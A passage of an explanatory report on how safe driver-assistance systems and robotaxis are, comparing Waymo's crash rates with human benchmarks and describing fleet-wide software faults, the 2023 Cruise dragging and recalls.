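Similar reports kept appearing in late 2026. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reported a record 236 Tesla crashes in July, four of them fatal. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described further cases from the same investigation.

A crash count can rise because a system is being used for more miles, even if the system isn't getting worse. Motorhead calculates that from January to September 2026, airbag crashes with Tesla's driver assistance on rose by 160% on highways, to 536, and by 186% on other roads, to 414, for a combined increase of about 170%. Full Self-Driving mileage was also growing, from 4.25 billion miles in 2025 toward about 10 billion in 2026, an increase of roughly 135%.

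Motorhead concludes that the system has become less safe per mile, but the crash reports include Autopilot crashes and the mileage excludes Autopilot miles. The share of Full Self-Driving miles driven off highways also rose, from 36% in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42% in the October 2026 one. At the 2025 collision rates, that shift alone would raise the overall rate by about 7%.

The reports are most useful for finding particular failures, because a handful of crashes with the same pattern can reveal a defect even when nobody knows how many miles the cars have driven. For example, the reports prompted NHTSA to open its investigation of Full Self-Driving in glare and fog.

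### Is a drunk, texting or tired driver safer with the system on?

None of these studies shows whether partial automation reduces crashes among drunk or drowsy drivers. HLDI and Cicchino couldn't tell whether the system was on or whether the driver was drunk or short of sleep, and Tesla's collision rates combine all drivers. The indirect evidence differs for each condition.

Emergency braking is the most promising protection for drunk, distracted and drowsy drivers, because it can brake before the driver notices the hazard. It doesn't require partial automation. Lane departure prevention may do less for drunk drivers, since Cicchino notes that it is less likely to keep a car on the road when the driver is impaired.

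Partial automation can keep the car in its lane and slow down for traffic while the driver looks at a phone, but drivers also do things other than driving more often when it is on. Suppose a driver texts for 5% of a trip when driving manually and 15% with partial automation. If texting multiplies the risk by 2.2 in manual driving, it raises the risk for the whole manual trip by 6%. For the automated trip to be no riskier, texting could multiply the risk by at most 1.4, so partial automation would have to remove two-thirds of the added risk of texting, assuming it changes nothing else. No study here measures whether it does.

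On North American highways in 2025, Tesla's driver monitoring recorded 0.44 signs of fatigue per 1,000 miles with Full Self-Driving and 1.34 in manual driving. Tesla takes this as evidence that the system makes driving less tiring, but the difference could also arise because people use the system at times of day when they are more alert. Fewer signs of fatigue also wouldn't show that an already exhausted driver can supervise the car safely.

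There is even less evidence about drunk drivers. Lane centering might prevent some of the weaving that alcohol causes, but a drunk driver is less able to catch the system's mistakes, as the Philadelphia crash showed. We don't know which effect is larger, so a driver who has been drinking has no good reason to count on partial automation for protection.

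## Do driverless cars crash less often than people?

Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people do on the city streets where they operate. By the company's own analysis, they had 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers through June 2026, and researchers at IIHS reached almost the same figure using a different method. The evidence on deaths is not yet firm, because fatal crashes are so rare that even 271 million driverless miles are barely enough for a comparison. Most other companies don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

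### Waymo's record through June 2026

Waymo compares its crashes with a human benchmark, the rate at which average drivers are involved in crashes in the places where its cars drive. For its own cars, it counts only crashes with no human driver in the car. The crash counts in this table are calculated from the rates and differences that Waymo publishes.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Difference |
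|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | −95% |

These differences are too large to be due to chance. Even for serious injuries, where Waymo had only three crashes, the data are consistent with a reduction of 85% to 99% if the benchmark is right. That count could still rise, because Waymo confirms serious injuries from police reports and lists a crash as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time.

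The results also hold in each of the five areas with enough miles to analyze. Each cell gives Waymo's rate per million miles, then the human benchmark.

| Area | Driverless miles | Any reported injury | Airbag in any vehicle | Serious injury or death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 / 1.95 | 0.30 / 1.32 | 0.01 / 0.10 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 / 6.71 | 0.32 / 1.93 | 0.02 / 0.39 |
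| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 / 2.49 | 0.28 / 1.23 | 0.00 / 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 / 3.25 | 0.24 / 2.32 | 0.00 / 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 / 6.44 | 0.23 / 2.77 | 0.00 / 0.22 |

Waymo's injury rate varies much less between cities than the human benchmark does. Its rate is 90% below the benchmark in San Francisco and 65% below it in Los Angeles, mainly because the benchmark is nearly three times as high in San Francisco. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in the smaller areas, which is only weak evidence that it is safer than people there. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes on average over the same distance, so a fleet no safer than people would have had none about 15% of the time.

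Intersections account for nearly half of the reduction in injury crashes. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark. They had 2 injury crashes involving no other road user, compared with an expected 72; 7 involving pedestrians, compared with 93; and 9 involving cyclists, compared with 65.

The improvement is smallest in front-to-rear crashes, with 88 that caused injury compared with an expected 169. These make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. A car can do much less to avoid being hit from behind than to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead. Waymo had 9 head-on crashes that set off an airbag, compared with an expected 13, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

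*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), an earlier peer-reviewed analysis, used the same approach on 56.7 million miles. It reported 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than the human benchmark, with a confidence interval of 87% to 99%. None of its 11 crash types showed a statistically significant increase.

### How Waymo estimates the human rate

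The benchmark starts from state records of police-reported crashes and miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo's researchers keep only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways, since the comparison covers surface streets.

They then weight the benchmark by where Waymo's cars drive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people have 6 injury crashes per million miles in a county's dense center and 2 in its suburbs, and do 20% of their driving in the center. The county average is 2.8. If Waymo does 70% of its driving in the center, the fair benchmark is (0.7 × 6) + (0.3 × 2), or 4.8. Using the county average would make Waymo look worse than it is.

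Because of the weighting, the benchmark can also change as the service expands. San Francisco's injury benchmark was 7.91 in an earlier edition of Waymo's figures and is now 6.71. The change hardly affects the conclusion, because Waymo's current rate is about 90% below either figure.

The third step corrects for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that people don't report 60% of property-damage-only crashes and 32% of injury crashes to the police. Waymo therefore divides the recorded human injury rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. The correction relies on a national estimate, and reporting may differ in the cities where Waymo operates. Without this correction, the benchmark would be 2.56 per million miles and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. The airbag and serious-injury benchmarks include no correction, although people probably fail to report some of those crashes too.

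Finally, Waymo counts the vehicles involved in crashes instead of the crashes themselves. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles of driving, which is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo's rate is its own crashed vehicles divided by its own miles, so it has to be compared with the 3.3 figure. Comparing it with the 1.9 figure would make a robotaxi that crashes as often as people look almost twice as dangerous.

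The count leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, because police records also leave out human drivers whose cars weren't hit. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes an SUV that entered a freeway, tried to drive around a Waymo and collided with a pickup, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. A crash like that wouldn't count if nothing touched the Waymo, even if the Waymo's driving had contributed. Leaving such crashes out makes the comparison fair, but it could hide harm that automated cars cause indirectly.

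### An independent count

In the IIHS study *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) dealt with the reporting problem by removing the Waymo crashes that a person wouldn't have reported, instead of adding unreported crashes to the human total.

The researchers began with 1,692 reports that companies had filed under the Standing General Order from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, involved a person driving manually or weren't really crashes, such as a parking barrier coming down on a car. They also excluded two incidents that had no usable description, which left 736.

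The three researchers read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They always counted a crash as reportable if an airbag opened. If someone complained of pain but then left the scene, they judged a police report unlikely. At least two of the three had to agree, and they discussed their disagreements. They answered yes for 80 crashes and maybe for 79, and counted every maybe as a yes, which makes the automated cars look worse.

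Waymo cars in driverless operation were involved in 64 of these 159 crashes. Over 50 million miles, that is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (rate ratio 0.32, 95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40).

This result depends heavily on the researchers' judgment. Before they sorted the incidents by severity, driverless Waymos had 372 incidents, or 7.4 per million miles. That is well above the human rate for police-reported crashes, but many of the incidents were very minor. In Waymo's more recent data, 41% of its reported collisions changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

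At the human rate, Waymo would have had 203 crashes. The difference would disappear only if the researchers had wrongly excluded at least 139 of the 308 Waymo incidents they left out. Across all companies, reports did mention police involvement in 16% of the incidents the researchers judged too minor. If the same share of Waymo's 308 belonged in the count, its rate would rise to about 2.3 per million miles, still 44% below the human rate.

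Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo was, or may have been, the main contributor in only 10 of the 64 crashes. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymos ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often per mile than human drivers did.

Waymos were also hit from behind 40% less often than other cars, though the confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates, 0.35 to 1.03, just includes 1, meaning no difference. These data show no sign that Waymos are hit from behind more often, which we would expect if, as people sometimes suggest, automated cars often brake so cautiously that other drivers run into them.

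### Why the two analyses give different figures

The analyses agree closely on injury crashes overall, although the rates behind them are very different.

| | Waymo, through June 2026 | Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Injury crashes per million miles, people | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Difference | −82% | −81% |
| San Francisco: Waymo | 0.67 | 0.31 |
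| San Francisco: people | 6.71 | 1.27 |
| San Francisco: difference | −90% | −76% |

Waymo includes every alleged injury in its own count and adds an estimate of unreported injuries to the human figures. Teoh and colleagues exclude the slightest injuries from Waymo's count and use the human figures as the police recorded them. Both injury rates are lower under the second method, but the ratio between them barely changes. This agreement between two methods with opposite weaknesses is the best reason to believe the result.

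The main disagreement is over San Francisco, where Waymo's human benchmark is more than five times as high as the rate that Teoh and colleagues calculated. The correction for unreported injuries accounts for a factor of about 1.5, and much of the rest probably comes from geography. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urbanized area, including Oakland and other surrounding cities, while Waymo's driverless cars mostly stayed within San Francisco itself during those years. Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive, so it is probably the better comparison for that city, though it involves more modeling.

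News reports quoted an IIHS figure for San Francisco that put Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes, including those that only damaged property, just 35% below that of human drivers. The figure is based on only 25 Waymo crashes in 16 million miles, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 4% to 58%. The human crash rate used for comparison may also be too low. More than half of the human crashes that police recorded in the San Francisco area involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix, which suggests that Bay Area police record fewer minor crashes. California's damage threshold for reporting a crash is also higher, at $1,000 compared with $300 in Arizona.

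In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but that figure is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles. The data are consistent with anything from one-eighth of the human rate to almost four times it. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there, with 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark.

### Evidence from insurance claims

Insurance claims don't depend on police reports, because an injured person or the owner of a damaged car has a reason to claim whether or not the police came. The reinsurance company Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare claims against Waymo with claims against human drivers in the same zip codes.

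Waymo had nine property damage claims and two injury claims over 25.3 million driverless miles, according to the summary in Jang (2026), *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*. These rates were 88% and 92% lower than those of human drivers, who would have had about 75 property damage claims and 25 injury claims over the same distance. An earlier study, covering 3.8 million miles, found 76% fewer property damage claims and no injury claims.

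New cars with good emergency braking explain little of Waymo's advantage. When the researchers compared Waymo with human-driven vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were almost as large, at 86% for property damage and 90% for injury.

Liability claims depend on who was responsible, so they are a better measure of how well the car drives than total crashes are. A driver who hits a stationary Waymo will usually have no claim against it. But two injury claims is a very small number, and some people file injury claims long after the crash.

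### Which crashes are missing, and the effect of empty cars

Researchers can also use the crash reports to study companies that don't publish their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types among automated cars with the mix in a national sample of police-reported crashes from 2021 to 2024. This method needs no mileage data, but it can't show whether automated cars crash more or less often.

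Crashes involving no other road user made up a much smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. The driverless share was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share, depending on how Jang decided which crashes were serious enough to include. For crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, it was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share. This second result is less certain, because a language model classified the crashes from the companies' descriptions, and its classifications of that type can't be checked against the federal forms.

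The clearest difference is in rear-end crashes. A rear-end crash between two human-driven cars has one striking car and one struck car, a ratio of 1. For driverless cars, Jang found a ratio of 0.12, or about one striking car for every eight struck. Without the company that had the most crashes, the ratio was 0.14, but the interval was wide, from 0 to 0.45.

Jang based this result on the points of contact recorded in the federal forms because the companies' descriptions were misleading. Of 26 crashes in which the forms showed the automated car striking the other vehicle, the language model recognized only 7 from the descriptions. Other studies that rely on such descriptions, including the one by Teoh and colleagues, may also miss some of these crashes, although people reading carefully may do better than the model.

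Driverless cars also have fewer injuries because many of them are empty, which is unrelated to how they drive. In 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, nobody was in the Waymo. In Jang's comparison, someone was hurt in 28% of driverless crashes and 66% of human ones. Excluding empty driverless cars raised the driverless figure to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap.

This applies to the share of crashes that cause injury. The effect on the injury rate per mile is smaller. In Teoh and colleagues' data, 6 of the 31 empty Waymos and 15 of the 33 occupied ones were in crashes that caused an injury or whose severity was unknown. If the empty cars had been in such crashes as often as the occupied ones, the total would have been about 29 instead of 21, and Waymo's rate would have been 65% below the human rate instead of 75%.

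A Waymo's airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, so empty seats can't explain the 82% reduction in airbag crashes either. Empty seats also don't protect pedestrians, whose injuries fell by more than those of any other group outside the car.

### Conditions the comparison doesn't cover

The evidence comes from surface streets in a few warm cities. Waymo has driven too little on freeways to compare its crash rate there with that of human drivers, and none of its current cities gets much snow. Its record in Phoenix is therefore weak evidence of how safely it would drive on an icy highway in Minnesota.

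Waymo's crashes also tended to happen on slower roads. In the IIHS study, nearly half were on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. None were on roads with limits above 45 mph, compared with a fifth of human crashes. Slow city streets have more intersections and pedestrians, which should mean more crashes per mile, but crashes at higher speeds cause worse injuries. Teoh and colleagues couldn't separate these effects because nobody publishes the miles driven at each speed limit.

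The benchmarks adjust poorly for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. People crash more often per mile late at night. If Waymo does more of its driving at night than people do, its benchmark is too low and the comparison understates its advantage. In the IIHS study, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human crashes, but without mileage by hour, these figures don't show how much Waymo drove at night.

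All these benchmarks also include drunk, distracted and drowsy drivers, so they don't show how Waymo compares with a sober, alert one.

Waymo employees developed the benchmark method, wrote most of the studies that use it, and took part in the insurance research. The company publishes the data behind its results, and journals have reviewed the main papers. IIHS is independent of Waymo but had to rely on mileage and crash descriptions from the company. A serious hidden error is unlikely to explain an 82% difference, since the human injury rate would have to be overstated more than fivefold. Such an error could matter more for smaller differences, such as those between cities or software versions.

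The figures also combine every version of Waymo's software. Most of the miles are recent because the service has grown quickly, but a flaw in the latest version might take months to show up in the total.

Insurers face a similar problem in new cities, where they have to set a price before a local crash record exists. In the pricing paper, Jang calculated how much weight an insurer should give each city's own record, with the rest going to the average across cities. Over 116 million miles in four cities, the weights were between 12% and 46%, so predictions for each city still depended mostly on the average. The weight is low when a city has few crashes or when cities differ little from one another.

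### How many miles would settle the question of deaths?

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison of fatal crashes because it says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. Fatal crashes are rare. In the IIHS study, human drivers in the same areas were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. That is higher than the national rate of 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, partly because the study counts every vehicle in a fatal crash and leaves out freeways.

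At that rate, human drivers would have had about six fatal involvements over Waymo's 271 million miles. The actual number would vary by chance, and if the expected number is μ, the probability of exactly *k* fatal involvements is e^−μ × μ^*k* ÷ *k*!. With μ at 6, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have one or none about 2% of the time, and two or fewer about 6% of the time. By the usual 95% standard, only a count of one or none would be evidence that the fleet is safer. The count includes crashes that the fleet did nothing to cause, such as a speeding driver hitting a robotaxi at a red light.

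The distance needed depends on how much safer the cars really are. The table shows roughly how many miles would give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, assuming the human rate is known exactly.

| True reduction in fatal involvements | Expected at the human rate | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7 | 330 million |
| 50% | 25 | 1.1 billion |
| 20% | 180 | 8 billion |

Waymo's total was just over 220 million miles at the end of March 2026 (Waymo, 2026), so it had added about 50 million in three months. At that pace, it would soon have enough miles to confirm an 80% reduction but would need about four more years to confirm a 50% reduction. A growing fleet would get there sooner, but by then Waymo would have long since replaced the software that drove the early miles.

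A 95% reduction in crashes that kill or seriously injure someone probably means that deaths have fallen too, because the same errors and speeds cause both. But deaths could have fallen by less than 95%, because some fatal crashes happen when another driver is going so fast that nothing the robotaxi does could prevent the death.

Waymo has also tested its software in simulations of fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo ran these simulations itself, and although they can show that the software would avoid particular human mistakes, they can't measure any new mistakes it would make.

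In January, Zipper (2026) published *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*. The title is still accurate for deaths and for robotaxis in general, but it is too sceptical about injury crashes involving Waymo on city streets, especially given the results IIHS published six months later.

### What is known about other companies

Waymo is the only major US robotaxi operator that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*.

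General Motors' robotaxi company Cruise had 41 police-reportable crashes in driverless operation before it took its cars off the road in late 2023. Its crash rate depends on how many miles those cars drove without a driver, which can't be determined from the federal crash data. The rate would be 8.2 crashes per million miles if they drove 5 million miles, twice the human rate in the IIHS study, but 2.1 if they drove 20 million, about half the human rate.

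Amazon's Zoox had 53 incidents in the IIHS sample, 10 of them serious enough to report to the police. None of the 53 is listed as driverless operation, so even if mileage data allowed an incident rate to be calculated, it would mostly reflect how the cars performed with a person on board to supervise.

Tesla began its robotaxi service in 2025, after the period that IIHS studied. Tesla's published collision rates for Full Self-Driving don't show how often driverless cars crash, because drivers were supervising those cars. Chinese companies such as Baidu run large driverless services in China, but the US reporting order doesn't apply there, so the American data don't include those services' crashes or miles.

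Waymo's results don't show how safe these companies' cars are, because automated driving systems differ enormously. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system, in simulation and on a University of Michigan test track. It demonstrated 6 of the 14 driving skills tested and crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human rate. This figure doesn't predict how any company's cars would perform, because Autoware.Universe is not a commercial robotaxi service and the tests did not take place in ordinary traffic. But it does show that a system designed to drive without supervision can still be far more dangerous than a person.

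Better reporting would make it possible to compare the companies directly. In April 2026, IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA to require every company to report its monthly mileage by location, to stop companies from blacking out entire crash descriptions, and to keep one up-to-date record per crash. Teoh and colleagues also want mileage split between driverless and supervised operation. They needed three researchers to read the descriptions of 977 incidents by hand, and they don't think that method can keep up as fleets grow.

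## Which failures are peculiar to driverless cars?

The cars in a driverless fleet run much the same software, so a single fault can affect thousands of them. Average crash rates don't show whether crashes share a cause. Waymo's shared faults have so far led mainly to traffic violations and blocked roads. In the most serious documented case, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street in 2023. Companies can correct a fault across a whole fleet within weeks, but one Waymo update introduced a new fault, and Waymos were entering closed freeway lanes again months after a fix.

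### Separate mistakes and shared ones

Drivers get drunk, distracted or drowsy independently of one another, and drunk driving clusters at night and on weekends, so police know roughly when to look for it. A software fault appears in any car with the same software that encounters its trigger, at any hour. On one day in April 2026, Waymos drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix five times, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed. On one day in May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into closed lanes.

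Two fleets can have the same average crash rate and pose very different risks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each fleet averages 10 crashes a month over the same mileage. In the first, every crash is independent of the others. In the second, independent mistakes cause 5 crashes a month, and a shared fault causes 100 more in any month with a severe flood. Severe floods occur in one month out of 20, so the average is 5 + (100 ÷ 20), or 10.

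| | Independent failures | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average crashes per month | 10 | 10 |
| Crashes in a typical month | About 10 | About 5 |
| Crashes in the worst month out of 20 | About 16 | About 105 |

The chance of a year without a flood is 0.95^12, or 54%. After such a year, the second fleet would look twice as safe as the first. The usual confidence intervals for crash rates wouldn't reveal the problem, because they are calculated as if crashes were independent. But the second fleet is easier to improve, since correcting one fault would halve its crashes.

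### The Cruise dragging of October 2023

At 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a woman was crossing a San Francisco street against the pedestrian signal. A driverless Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver had just pulled away side by side from a green light. The woman crossed the Cruise's lane, then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking first and threw her into the Cruise's path. The Nissan's driver fled.

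*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

| Seconds from the Cruise's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk while the Cruise is moving at about 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise's lane, and the car has reached about 13.5 mph |
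| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her |
| −2.0 | The Cruise's software stops tracking her reliably |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | The software commands the car to brake and steer |
| 0 | The Cruise hits her at 18.6 mph and runs over her |
| +1.78 | The car stops |
| +1.83 | It starts to pull over with her underneath |
| +8.8 | It stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet |

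The first weakness was in prediction. The software correctly predicted that the woman would leave the Cruise's lane before the car arrived, so the car sped up while she was still in front of it. Koopman argues that speeding up was inconsistent with California's rule on approaching pedestrians in crosswalks, and it left less time to deal with a surprise. The software also predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that could meet, but didn't account for a possible collision between them.

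Then the software lost its record of her. By the time the car braked, it was responding to an unidentified object. According to Exponent's analysis, the car would have avoided her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane.

Finally, the software misclassified the collision as a side impact. Cruise had programmed its cars to move out of traffic after some collisions, and this one began to do so a twentieth of a second after stopping. A side camera showed the woman's lower legs throughout. The car stopped early only because the software detected a slipping wheel. Otherwise, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

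Whether a good human driver would have avoided hitting her is debatable. Cruise employees called the scenario unrealistic, but Koopman points out that at least some drivers would have braked or swerved on seeing a pedestrian in trouble in the next lane. The dragging is a clearer failure. Exponent accepted that an attentive person would have noticed an impact and checked before driving on.

Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds, but it was already moving. Koopman thinks a car should wait briefly for remote staff after a collision, and suggests that criticism of stalled robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars pull over so quickly.

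In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. It estimated that without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. At that rate, a small fleet might not have such a collision for years, but a fleet driving as much as Waymo's recently has, about 50 million miles in three months, would have between 2 and 20 a year.

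### What Cruise told regulators

The morning after the crash, Cruise employees described it to NHTSA in a video call but did not mention the dragging. They tried to show a video of the crash, but technical problems kept the part with the dragging from playing, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video that day, but it left the dragging out of its written report that afternoon and out of a second report ten days after the crash.

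California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said Cruise hadn't told it about the dragging either, though San Francisco officials did see the full video. According to Koopman, more than 100 people at Cruise knew by the time of these discussions. On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits.

In November 2024, Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record to influence the agency's investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Prosecutors can still pursue the charge if Cruise breaks its three-year agreement with them.

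The omission also matters for studies that rely on companies' crash descriptions, because researchers could have counted Cruise's crashes accurately without learning that the car in this one drove on with someone underneath.

### School buses and a faulty update

In Texas, drivers must stay stopped for a school bus while it displays its stop signals. In September 2025, Waymos that had stopped for school buses began driving on too soon. Waymo traced the fault to a software release dated August 20, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

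Waymo's software already had features to keep its cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how the software predicted the behavior of other road users. As a result, it sometimes wrongly calculated that a Waymo car waiting for a school bus was in the way, and moved the car on.

Waymo received 12 citations for this behavior but reported no collisions. By November 17, eight weeks after the first known case, it had corrected the software in all 3,067 affected cars. It filed the recall in December, after the repair was complete. The corrected software prioritizes staying stopped for the bus over getting out of the way.

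When announcing the recall, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, cited the company's low rate of injury crashes involving pedestrians but acknowledged that its cars should behave better around school buses (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). A fleet can have a low average crash rate and still repeat one dangerous mistake.

A petition to NHTSA alleges that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. The agency opened a review on October 9, 2026, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2026). It hasn't decided whether to grant the petition. The petitioner supplied links to three videos, which can't show how often the cars speed, and the file lists no crashes. Some of the vehicles are Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel or brake pedal that a passenger could use to intervene.

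### Floodwater and closed freeways

Waymo also has to keep its cars within the conditions they are designed for. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed and kept going (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). The mistake was in how the software responded to the water, so better sensors alone wouldn't have helped. Nobody was hurt, according to The Next Web (2026).

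Waymo restricted its 3,791 cars that day, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads that were likely to flood. When it filed the recall in May, it was still working on a permanent fix. Two weeks later, it suspended service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and problems with cars entering flooded areas, SFist (2026) reported.

Failures in freeway construction zones have proved harder to fix. In the spring incidents in Phoenix and the Bay Area, the software failed to recognize construction zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo stopped its freeway service and began installing new software. It started returning to freeways on June 25, and all its driverless cars had the new software by June 29.

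By November, Waymos were entering closed lanes again. The DMV said three had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo said there was no collision and nobody was hurt. On November 11, the DMV banned the company's driverless cars from California freeways, noting that earlier corrections hadn't stopped the problem. Waymo then paused freeway driving in all five areas where it had been available (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

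Later that month, Waymo issued two recalls covering 4,488 cars, one for entering closed freeway lanes and one for failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The freeway recall followed 11 entries into closed lanes and had no final fix (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*).

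### When remote staff are too slow or wrong

Driverless cars can request help from people in a remote center, who provide information or advice in unusual situations. But an event that leads one car to request help may lead hundreds to request it at once. On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymos stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing other drivers to swerve around them.

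Waymo programs its cars to treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 on the day of the outage. But the cars sometimes sent remote staff requests to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that a spike in these requests created a backlog, and that the delays added to congestion. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also disrupted cellular networks.

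A backlog can grow quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten staff each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. Normally they receive five a minute, and cars hardly wait. If a power failure raises this to 30 a minute, the queue grows by ten cars a minute. After ten minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait five minutes for an answer.

Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about outages so that they could cross unlit intersections more decisively. This should reduce the number of requests, but it also leaves more decisions to the software, and the Cruise case shows the danger of a car acting before anyone has checked.

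Remote staff can also give the wrong answer. On January 12, 2026, after the school bus recall, an empty Waymo in Austin correctly stopped for a bus that was picking up children. The car sent remote staff a query about whether the vehicle was a school bus with active signals. A worker in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

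Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so driving past a school bus is not unique to driverless cars. This case was unusual because the car stopped correctly and then someone hundreds of miles away caused the mistake. The software update couldn't prevent that. The NTSB is still investigating this and similar incidents.

### Obstructing emergency crews

A robotaxi that stops when its software can't handle a situation may avoid a collision but block an ambulance, and crash rates don't count that delay. Cruise's cars had repeatedly interfered with emergency crews in San Francisco before one dragged a pedestrian. In August 2023, another collided with a fire truck, injuring the robotaxi's passenger, and the DMV asked Cruise to scale back its operations.

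The problem could be much worse in a disaster, when many cars might stall just as emergency crews need the roads. After the San Francisco power failure, Axios raised the possibility of hundreds of stalled robotaxis getting in the way after an earthquake, flood or fire. During the power failure, Waymo paused its service and told its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to depots in stages.

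Moving cars can obstruct emergency services too. In one of the incidents behind California's freeway ban, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280.

California has approved rules that require companies to answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. Local officials will also be able to electronically order driverless cars out of an emergency zone, according to California Insider's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*. These rules would help most when communications still work, which isn't certain in a major disaster.

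### How well do recalls work?

Recalling an ordinary car often means persuading its owner to take it to a garage. Waymo owns its fleet, so it can change the software or restrict where the cars go without waiting for individual owners to act.

| Fault in Waymo's cars | Cars recalled | Correction |
|---|---|---|
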